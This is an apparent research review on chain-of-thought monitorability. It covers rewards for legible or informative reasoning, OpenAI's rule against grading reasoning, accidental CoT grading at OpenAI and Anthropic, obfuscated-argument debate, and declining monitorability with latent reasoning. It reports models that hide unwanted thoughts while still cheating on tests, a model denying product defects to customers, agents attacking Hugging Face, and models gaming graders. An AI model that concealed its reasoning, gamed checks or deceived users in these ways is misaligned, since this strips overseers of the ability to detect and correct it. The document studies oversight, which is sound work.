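Other studies have found closer resemblances. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* describes a regular pattern in R1's reasoning, which formulates the problem and then repeatedly explores solutions and checks them. A person working carefully might do the same. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared the length of R1's reasoning with the time people took on seven kinds of task. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), R1 wrote more where people took longer, both within and across tasks, and the result held for five other open models.

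Similar effort doesn't imply a similar method. People and pocket calculators both need more operations to multiply longer numbers. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of content moderation decisions, likewise cautions that correlations don't imply a similar method. De Varda's critics also questioned whether the length of a chain of thought measures effort. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls length a coarse measure and cites de Varda's reply to one critic, which was that a model's text can account for the effort of human thinking without being faithful.

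The maze experiments give some reason for caution. On mazes like those in training, a network's reasoning grew longer as the search got harder. On unfamiliar mazes, length no longer tracked difficulty. On 100 trivial mazes without walls, the network often wrote until it ran out of space, and it solved only five. Length seems to have reflected familiarity more than difficulty. The network was trained only on mazes, so the finding may not apply to R1. The effect of familiarity also has a human parallel, since people tend to be quick at what they have practised.

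Comparing models with people is also difficult because people are unreliable judges of their own reasoning. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the rightmost pair. None mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

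This weakens the contrast with Claude's addition quite a lot. An adult who adds 36 and 59 at a glance might also describe carrying the 1, because they learned to explain it that way at school. Claude and the adult both give their explanations after the answer, and psychologists generally trust such accounts less than what people say while still working on a problem. People thinking aloud still leave out whatever they do without noticing, so the recordings that Li and colleagues used are also an incomplete record of human reasoning.

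Still, a listener who hears a person give the wrong reason can often guess the real one, because the listener has a similar mind and knows what tends to sway people. Nobody would have guessed from Claude's explanation that it had combined an estimate near 92 with a last digit of 5. Researchers needed access to the network's activations to find that out.

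## Should a model be rewarded for readable reasoning?

In experiments, developers have made models' reasoning easier to check by rewarding them for it, usually with some loss of accuracy. The best evidence against training on the chain of thought concerns a different practice, penalizing models for unwanted thoughts revealed in it. People debating the issue often conflate these two practices with a third, rewarding valid steps, which is how process supervision began.

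Three lines that a model might write about the face-mask problem show how the practices differ:

| Line in the chain of thought | Reward for valid steps | Reward for readable wording | Penalty for unwanted content |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three outings, two masks each, so 六 masks a day" (六 is Chinese for six) | full marks | loses marks | none |
| "There are 2 days in a day, so 6 × 2 = 12" | no marks | full marks | none |
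| "They only check the final number, so I'll guess" | no marks | full marks | applies |

### Training against a small verifier

Much of the evidence for rewarding readability comes from OpenAI. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems, at first rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer as the model solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the text became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

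The team then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. They reliably judged solutions from before the training, but were slower and less accurate with later ones, especially on problems the model often got wrong. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions.

To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. A "prover" writes solutions, and a much smaller "verifier" scores how convincing they are. The prover has two roles. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, wrong solutions that do. Each round of training goes as follows:

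1. The team trains a fresh verifier on solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones.
2. The prover, reset to its original state, receives problems that the verifier has not trained on, each with a randomly chosen role.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the prover for solutions that convince the verifier and fit the role.
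4. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, join the training data for the next verifier.

Suppose the prover writes four solutions to one problem. The verifier's scores, measured from their average, determine the rewards:

| Solution | Score relative to the average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
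| Correct | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.4 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the model gets a lower reward for a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier than for a wrong one that convinces it. Training went better with this rule than with one that put correctness first. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under the correctness-first rule, the two roles quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

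Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more reliably. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and it solved many more problems than the original model did. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

The sneaky role may have been essential. When the team dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, people got no better at judging its solutions, although the team warns that this pilot study had design flaws. The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had been trained with about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover, but became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than that. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the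 solutions were accurate but hard to read.

This is good evidence that text a small model can check is also easier for people to check, at least on easy mathematics with known answers. It doesn't show that the text is faithful to the model's reasoning, because Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as whether a reader can verify a solution, regardless of how the prover reasoned about it.

They also suggest the tax arises because the same text has to serve as both the working and the explanation. A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, splits these jobs between two models. One is trained only to be correct, and the other, the translator, learns to turn the first model's finished solutions into a form that a weaker system can check. This should avoid the loss of accuracy, but checking the translation shows whether the answer is right, not how the first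 model found it.

### DeepSeek's reward for using one language

DeepSeek's problem was only with how its model worded its reasoning. When it trained R1-Zero, it did not constrain the content of the reasoning, because it suspected that human examples would keep a model from finding "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the main languages of its original training data.

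For R1, DeepSeek first had the model imitate thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. It then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

reward = words in the target language / all words

DeepSeek adds to the reward for the answer a score for the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the language of the problem. For an English problem, a chain of thought with 90 English words and 10 Chinese ones earns 0.9. DeepSeek found that this made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. *Cross-lingual Collapse* points out that DeepSeek did not measure how far the language had drifted.

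*Think Natively* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was supposed to reason in the language of the question. Without the language reward, the model was more accurate but responded to every question in English. Both results fit the theorem that a cap on language drift also caps the expected reward, though neither tests it.

The language-consistency reward only counts words in the target language. It would give a full score to o3's "they escalate—they vantage" and to a fluent but false account of how a model reached its answer. But because the score doesn't depend on meaning, it gives a model no direct incentive to hide anything.

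DeepSeek was less careful about this in R1's safety training. It based the helpfulness reward only on the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but based the safety reward on the reasoning as well, so R1 could lose reward for what it wrote in its reasoning.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Readable reasoning can still leave out most of what explains the answer. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on coding, mathematics and Lean tasks whose automatic tests a model could pass by cheating. A language model then scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, which is how fully the reasoning accounts for the answer.

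When the automatic test alone determined the reward, legibility was at least 3.97 on all three tasks, so rewarding readable wording would have corrected almost nothing. Coverage, however, was only 0.81 for coding, 2.13 for mathematics and 0.98 for Lean.

In a follow-up, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded a model for reasoning that is informative about its output. Their measure is conditional mutual information, which is the amount that reading the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who has already seen the question. To estimate it, they have the model attempt each question several times and give each attempt the reward

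r = (1 / output length) × ln( p(output given its own chain of thought) / average p(output given each attempt's chain of thought) )

All the probabilities come from the model itself. Suppose a customer asks about a phone with a faulty battery, and the model makes four attempts at a reply. In the first, it thinks "the battery is faulty and I should tell them", which makes its honest reply 90% likely. The chains of thought from the other three attempts would each make that reply 30% likely. The average is 45%, so the reward before the division by length is ln(0.9/0.45), or about 0.69. If the model had only thought "I should be polite" in the first attempt, and the honest reply were 30% likely after any of the four chains of thought, the reward would be ln(0.3/0.3), which is zero.

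Comparing attempts makes it harder for a model to earn the reward by copying the answer into its reasoning. If every attempt leads to the same answer, each chain of thought predicts it equally well and the reward is zero.

Training also uses two other rules. The first caps the reward so that the most informative quarter of the attempts all receive the same amount, which directs training towards the less informative ones. The second penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain of thought. Without this penalty, a model could make its text informative by inventing a private code, such as starting with "well" whenever it was going to refuse. The reward does not require valid steps or clear prose.

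Anwar and colleagues mostly tested the method on models whose reasoning had become less informative. One was a Qwen model that often cheated on programming problems, meaning its programs passed the tests it could see but failed a hidden one. A monitor tried to detect this cheating from the reasoning alone.

| | Before | After the new training | After rewarding length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
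| Correct programs | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The last column covers models that the team rewarded only for writing more, until their reasoning was about as long as that of the models in the middle column. Length therefore explains little of the gain in detection. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

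Rewarding the text changed the model's behaviour a great deal here, although a common objection is that it changes only how the reasoning looks. When Anwar and colleagues gave the retrained model's reasoning to the original model, the original model also wrote mostly correct programs. The training had made the model choose an honest approach more often and made its remaining dishonesty easier to see.

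The result was similar for a customer-service model that had learned to deny product defects. Denials fell from 55.6% of the relevant conversations to 24.5%, and the share of denials that the monitor detected rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. The repair was incomplete, since the model had denied defects in only 0.7% of conversations before it learned to deceive.

The results were weaker when the original problem was that the reasoning was too short. Training GPT-OSS-120B to be brief had lowered its monitorability score on graduate-level science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, but on competition mathematics it recovered only 24% of the loss. A plain reward for length was competitive on this test.

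The method also helped a 7-billion-parameter model whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. Anwar and colleagues had a monitor read part of the model's reasoning about a harmful request and predict whether the answer would be unsafe. On three benchmarks, the monitor's accuracy rose from 64–68% to 70–75%, where guessing scores 50%. It is less clear that the method makes a model rely more on what it writes. On science questions, the share of chains of thought with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 41.9% to at most 45.5%, well within the margin of error.

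A capable model might learn to game the reward. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B during training that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable. The model then copied its answer into its reasoning 2.5 times on average, compared with 0.5 times under an ordinary prompt. The estimated information rose from 0.051 to 0.064, which they don't consider a meaningful difference, and the model openly tried to exploit the grader in only about 1% of attempts. They don't know whether the gains would last through further training or hold in a model that was trying to evade a monitor.

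### OpenAI's rule against supervising reasoning

In May 2023, OpenAI praised process supervision because it directly rewards a model for following an "aligned chain-of-thought". In September 2026, its chief scientist described a rule against supervising the reasoning process at all.

The change of mind began before those dates. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that OpenAI saw its first convincing results with reasoning models in mid-2023, and understood the potential of monitoring their chains of thought while developing them. He argues that much of such a model's ability comes from the reasoning it writes. If training rewards only the results, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of that text, so developers can read it to find out how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations. Rewarding the text itself could create that incentive.

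Pachocki says that when OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it. If users could have read the reasoning, OpenAI would presumably have had to make it presentable. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training models on it.

Kirchner and colleagues published their results from OpenAI that same year, so the company was still experimenting with rewards for readable solutions. But they too warned that pressure on the chain of thought might encourage a model to hide its intent, which was one reason they proposed a separate translator.

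The evidence for the warning comes from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025), which reports that models stopped writing down unwanted thoughts when penalised for them, but most of the misbehaviour continued. That December, OpenAI described the chain of thought as a private space where a model can think whatever it wants without being punished.

The rule is compatible with some of what OpenAI believed in 2023. Labellers were then looking for algebra mistakes, and a model has little reason to hide its intentions when solving a competition problem. OpenAI has since started using the reasoning as evidence about the model, and rewarding the reasoning makes it less reliable for that purpose.

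OpenAI has become less confident in that evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented the models' lack of control as reassuring. Six months later, Pachocki wrote that models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do much more without writing any reasoning down. He added that reasoning now blends into tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those, which makes them harder to separate from the reasoning it wants to leave unsupervised.

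Not grading the reasoning also doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability could rise when only answers earned a reward, although it was consistently lower on harder tasks. Anwar and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy dropped sharply on the mathematics and Lean tasks even though nobody was grading the reasoning.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* gives two possible explanations for why training on a model's answers can also change its reasoning. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning as well. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning too. The paper proposes a remedy for each, and using both gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

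A KL penalty, which holds a model close to its original way of writing, may not help either. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model's reasoning matched its output in the run without the penalty but not in the run with it. Two runs are weak evidence, but they give some reason not to assume that familiar wording means honest reasoning.

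### The accidental grading of 2026

OpenAI also accidentally broke its own rule. In 2026, it built a system to detect training on chains of thought and scanned its earlier training runs with it. OpenAI found that some graders, the language models whose scores determine rewards, had access to the reasoning of the models they graded. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader with this access scored 1.5% of the model's attempts in the affected part of training.

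OpenAI investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor. It compared the grader's scores with and without access to the reasoning and found no easily measurable difference. A monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training, and OpenAI got the same score when it retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the mistake. It also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded chains of thought, nearly always on more attempts than in any released model's training. The properties it measured did not change substantially.

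OpenAI invited Redwood Research to comment on a draft. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion that the damage was probably small, and estimated that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models.

The remaining concern is about effects too rare for these measurements to detect. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected attempts, GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned wanting power, and the grader had marked it down only in those cases. That would be 15 attempts in a million. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, which looks like an error in multiplying 1.5% by 0.1%.) The model might gradually have learned not to mention such goals, with no change in its monitorability score. Redwood puts the chance that the grading suppressed concerning statements of this kind at perhaps 3%.

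Such a small share could matter because the training runs are so large. OpenAI's comparison of graders might have missed a 1% disagreement rate, since graders without access to the reasoning could disagree about 3% of the time just because their instructions differed. If training used ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, a 1% disagreement rate on 1.5% of them would still affect 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI's experiments are reassuring about the properties they measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but training might affect rare admissions differently.

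If the grading did have this effect, Redwood expects the models would still reveal a harmful action in their reasoning while carrying it out, but would give less early evidence of their goals. Redwood also warns against focusing too much on this one mistake, because models can also learn uninformative reasoning by imitating earlier models or as a side effect of training on outputs.

OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing, but it gave no evidence for some of its assurances, so readers still have to take those on trust. Redwood says the post would not convince anyone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

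### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic made the same kind of mistake, exposing chains of thought in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for the affected Claude models, according to Redwood's review. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that Anthropic's case for the safety of its models did not rely much on reading their reasoning, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority. In the same post, Redwood congratulated OpenAI on apparently having kept chains of thought out of training. OpenAI later disclosed that it hadn't entirely done so.

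Anwar and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when instructed to. The finding doesn't show whether the company rewards the reasoning text in training, and there is no other evidence about its training rules.

### Which evidence bears on which reward?

OpenAI's rule excludes all three kinds of reward, but the evidence that models hide their thoughts comes from penalties on content. The main evidence against rewarding valid steps is that models exploit weak judges, which is a problem of accuracy more than of honesty. The prover–verifier games support rewarding validity and clarity together, but can't separate their effects, because either a mistake or a confusing explanation can lead a small verifier to give a lower score. DeepSeek's experience concerns only wording. It shows a small loss of performance,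 but DeepSeek didn't test whether R1's reasoning became less faithful.

The three are harder to separate in practice. A language model that grades a solution for clarity also reads its content, and may give a lower mark for an alarming sentence even if nobody told it to. That is why the accidental grading was worrying, even though nobody meant to punish particular thoughts. A count of English words can't have this effect. Kirchner's verifier was unlikely to have it, because it learned only from whether answers to arithmetic problems were right.

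A developer who wants readable reasoning is safer rewarding it with narrow measures that admissions in the reasoning can't affect than with a general-purpose grader. Using the translator is probably safer still, because it leaves the original reasoning unrewarded and available to a monitor, and people can read the translation. But the translation is an explanation written after the fact, like Claude's account of carrying the 1.

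## What would unfamiliar reasoning do to oversight?

If a model's steps are valid but its argument is unfamiliar, an overseer can still catch errors but will struggle to tell what the argument is for or how far its method extends. If the steps look familiar but the model computes its answer differently, an overseer who approves them has little idea what the model will do in a new situation. Recent measurements mainly show that models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and provide much less evidence about whether that reasoning is unfamiliar.

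### Catching errors and judging purpose

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists three things for monitoring to detect: mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. Unfamiliar reasoning mostly affects the last.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up its website, and the agent proposes 40 changes with a reason for each. An engineer can confirm that every change works and that none touches a forbidden system. But if the overall design is new to her, she may not be able to tell whether change 17, which copies customer records to another server, is meant to improve speed or do something else. If a colleague had designed it, she would know roughly why the copy was there.

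She would also struggle to say when the design will stop working. Readers of the computer's proof of the binomial identity have the same difficulty, because checking G shows that this identity holds but not which other sums the trick works for. She could reject whatever she doesn't understand, but then the company would lose the good ideas along with the bad, as Byrnes described.

Oversight faces a different problem when a model's text describes a familiar method that the model didn't use. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the 1, but the model had combined a rough estimate with a memorised last digit. An overseer who approved that explanation would expect the model to add longer numbers just as well. Suppose it added 3,648 and 5,971 by the same two pathways, with an estimate that could be off by 1%. The last digit must be 9, but 19 numbers within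 1% of the true sum end in 9, so the model would probably get the answer wrong.

Pachocki treats behaviour in new situations as the central difficulty of alignment. He writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training, so OpenAI has to test this by observation, and it has relied mainly on reading the chain of thought. His example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. He also warns that a model whose thoughts seem aligned can learn, under enough pressure to reach hard goals, to change those thoughts to fit the goal, in which case a reviewer might approve of every sentence and still be wrong about what the model will do.

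### A flaw that nobody can find

Even catching errors becomes difficult when an argument is long. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described the obfuscated arguments problem. They were testing debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two debaters defend opposite answers, and a human judge follows the dispute from step to step until it is small enough to settle. The hope was that the honest debater would point out the false step on which a false conclusion must rest. In trials with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate.

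Suppose, for example, that a debater claims a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. He splits the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and asserts that each range contains no divisor. Exactly one of these assertions is false. His opponent can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the divisors, and nobody knows how to find them in a number that size. She therefore knows that one of the assertions is false but can't tell which.

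A judge who examines 20 of the 1,000 steps at random has a 2% chance of picking the false one. He would have to examine 500 to have a 50% chance. In this example he could accept the quick test instead, but most questions don't have one, and the honest debater may have good reasons for doubt that she can't demonstrate.

The judge also can't just distrust long arguments. If an honest argument has 100 steps and each is 99% reliable, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, assuming that errors are independent. "There must be a mistake somewhere" is therefore as fair an objection to honest arguments as to dishonest ones. Accepting every argument in which nobody finds a flaw will let some false ones through, but rejecting them all will mean losing many true conclusions.

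Unfamiliarity probably makes this worse. The 2% figure is for a reviewer who picks steps at random. An experienced mathematician reading a familiar kind of proof goes straight to the steps where such proofs usually fail, but she doesn't know which steps those are in an argument unlike any she has seen.

### Estimating instead of searching

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed an answer called prover–estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks an estimate to challenge as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim, which the prover breaks up in turn. The estimator does well if its probabilities are hard to improve on.

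In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor. The prover doesn't know which range contains the divisor either, so it can't show that any of these estimates is wrong. But multiplying the thousand probabilities together gives only about 37%, which is far too low to establish that the number is prime, so the dishonest side no longer gains from an error that neither side can find.

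Brown-Cohen and his colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent. The main condition is stability, which means that small changes in the estimates must not greatly change the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold is unstable, because raising the probability of each step from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the probability of the whole chain from 37% to 90%. An honest debater who relies on such a chain to defend a true conclusion may therefore lose unless someone finds a more stable argument, such as one with several independent lines of support. The proof also requires that people can judge the smallest claims correctly.

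This is progress on the original problem, but the proof concerns idealised debaters, not trained models. It also addresses only whether a claim is true. The engineer with 40 proposed changes could learn from such a debate that the website will get faster and still not know why the customer records are moving, unless someone makes that the subject of the debate.

### Measuring what a monitor can see

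Companies and governments have meanwhile tried to measure how much an overseer learns from the reasoning of real models. OpenAI published a suite of 13 evaluations in December 2025, covering 24 settings, and they come in three designs:

- In an intervention test, the researchers change something, for example by adding a hint to the question, and the monitor has to work out from the chain of thought why the model's behaviour changed.
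- In a process test, the problem has only a few possible solutions. Experts list them, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

*Monitoring Monitorability* defines the score as the share of cases the monitor catches (the true positive rate) times the share it correctly clears (the true negative rate), much like the score Xiong and colleagues used. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets and the scoring code, so outsiders can run many of the same tests.

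The first results were fairly encouraging. In almost every setting, a monitor did much better with the chain of thought than with the model's actions and answers alone, and models that thought for longer were easier to monitor. Two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably lower monitorability. The exception was a test of whether models reveal that they are flattering the user, where it was very low.

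Model size was more worrying. OpenAI trained a family of models that differed a hundredfold in pretraining compute, the computing power used to learn to predict text. At the same level of ability, a smaller model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. A developer could therefore gain some monitorability by using the smaller model, but this would take more computation and sacrifice a little ability. OpenAI calls this a monitorability tax. It trained each model only once, so the trend may be less regular than it looks.

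Nine months later, the scores had dropped. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, which describes "a substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter outputs don't fully explain the decline.

The actual cause is harder to identify. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that the usual definition of monitorability combines the model's ability to write legible and faithful reasoning with the monitor's ability to understand it. A score may therefore fall because the model left something out or because it wrote everything down in terms the monitor couldn't follow.

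### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Two later studies isolate the reasoning that models don't write down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's attempt to find out which parts of training affect monitorability. It uses two stand-ins for monitorability: how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains.

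Pretraining affected how well models reasoned without writing. Models that predicted text better, as measured by lower perplexity, did better, and so did models with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. If better text prediction is itself a cause, developers can't avoid the problem just by leaving the chain of thought ungraded.

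A change of architecture in OpenAI's Astra model caused a public argument. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which the network passes its internal results through the same block of layers several times before writing anything. A 60-layer network that runs 20 of its layers five times performs 140 layers of computation for each token, and none of the extra work appears as text. Looped designs are attractive because they can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

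Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. He also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and the findings on pretraining support that prediction. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

The AI Security Institute measured how hard a problem a model can solve without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes.

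The minutes are estimates of difficulty, not direct measures of hidden reasoning, since a model may recognise a problem that a student has to work through. Still, recognition alone is unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold increase, which also fits Baherwani and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.5 already did almost all of the arithmetic in their tests without written steps.

These measurements bear on unfamiliar and unwritten reasoning as follows:

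| Measurement | What it tests | Which kind of reasoning it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's intervention and outcome-property tests | Whether a monitor can infer a cause or a result | Both, mixed with the monitor's skill |
| OpenAI's process tests | Whether the text reveals which known method the model used | Both, but only for methods that experts have listed |
| Astra's lower score | Mostly the same abilities as the earlier suite | Both, in unknown proportions |
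| Problems solved without a chain of thought | How much the model can do without writing | Unwritten |
| Control over the chain of thought | How far the model can choose what to write | Mainly unwritten |

None of these tests would reliably detect a valid but unfamiliar argument that a model had written out in full. The model could even get a high score, because a monitor can notice that the model used a hint without understanding the rest of the mathematics. The process tests come closest, but they start from experts' lists of known solutions. Researchers could adapt them by counting how often a model reaches a correct answer by a route that isn't on the list, and asking the experts whether they can follow it.

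The decline in 2026 is good evidence that models can do more without writing out their reasoning, but weak evidence that the reasoning they do write has become more alien.

### How long will the text be useful?

The case for reading chains of thought rests on models' need to use written text as memory. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several companies and research institutes, argues that the most serious harms would take sophisticated planning. A model has to write down the intermediate results of a long plan, as it does with a long calculation, so an overseer who reads the text should see at least part of the plan. The paper calls this opportunity for oversight useful but imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

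In the November talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) gives a second reason for optimism, that models struggled to suppress information even when told to. He lists four threats to monitorability: drift away from legible English, direct pressure on the text in training, indirect effects of other training, and a move to reasoning in the network's internal states. Only the drift makes written reasoning unfamiliar. A glossary or a better reader might help with that, but neither can recover reasoning the model never wrote.

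The argument about memory still holds after the 2026 results, but a plan now has to be longer before it applies. A plan needn't appear in the text if the network can handle it without writing it down, and networks can now do this with longer plans. Plans beyond that limit should still leave traces. The AI Security Institute also thinks monitoring remains useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning, although 凤凰网科技 reports that the institute's researchers see no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

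Pachocki still calls the chain of thought critical for studying the Astra models, but he writes that OpenAI's ability to depend on it is "progressively diminishing". He hopes to strengthen it and combine it with monitors that have direct access to a network's activations. He also expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, and thinks developers should not scale up their systems faster than that confidence allows.

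Experts outside OpenAI had reached a similar view some months earlier. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI Security Institute published in May, draws on a literature review and 25 interviews with people at AI companies, government bodies, charities and universities. It covers five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal activity, the form in which it stores memories, and training that makes it report honestly. It concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. The form of memory matters because today's agents mostly keep notes in text, which an overseer can read. If they stored memories as lists of numbers instead, a plan could carry over from one session to the next without appearing in words.

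The interviews recorded informed opinion about the future, and the institute's next report added data. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in December that many of the properties they had been tracking were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

None of this settles whether developers should go back to process supervision. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, generally favors protecting the chain of thought as a source of evidence, but says process supervision may turn out to be the right approach even if it makes reasoning less monitorable. That tradeoff would make sense for engineering calculations, where the main danger is a wrong answer, but less sense for an agent with access to a company's servers, where the overseer mainly needs to know what the agent is trying to do.

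### Who did what, and why

Overseers also read reasoning after something has gone wrong. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face.

In *Suspicious Minds*, published in the legal publication *Lawfare*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) start from that attack and several similar incidents, and argue that AI systems that nobody can monitor undermine accountability. In their view, AI systems must not become harder to scrutinize as they become more capable. They call the agents' attack a "conspiracy", a word that implies a shared purpose as well as a series of actions.

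Server logs can show what an agent did, but investigators usually need other evidence to learn why, and the reason affects what should happen next. If an agent broke into a server because it misread its instructions, the developer might fix the instructions. If it knew the server was off limits and went ahead, the developer has to worry about every other task the model performs. Investigators can sometimes tell these cases apart by reading what the agent wrote before it acted.

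Unfamiliar reasoning would make such evidence harder to interpret, but investigators would still have a complete record and time to study it, as mathematicians do with the Riemann proof. o3's "watchers" puzzled readers until researchers had compared many examples. Unwritten reasoning leaves no such record. Familiar text that doesn't match the computation may cause investigators the most trouble, because it offers a plausible motive that could be false. People also give false accounts of their motives, and courts have long experience of testing those accounts against other evidence, but they have very little experience of doing so with AI agents.

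### What could replace reading the text?

Machine-checked results are the strongest substitute when the worry is a hidden flaw. Lean's kernel checks every inference rather than a sample of 20 steps out of 1,000, which is how people could accept 17 million lines in about a day without knowing how the argument worked. An obfuscated argument would fail the check because the kernel would reject the false step wherever it was. This holds even if the argument is unfamiliar or the model found it by a process it didn't write down.

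The method works only for claims that someone can state formally. A programmer can prove that a sorting program always returns a sorted list, but nobody has a formal statement of what makes medical advice sensible or a company's strategy acceptable. Even where a specification exists, it may leave out something important. An agent could prove that its 40 changes make the website faster, but the proof would not cover the customer records unless the specification mentioned them.

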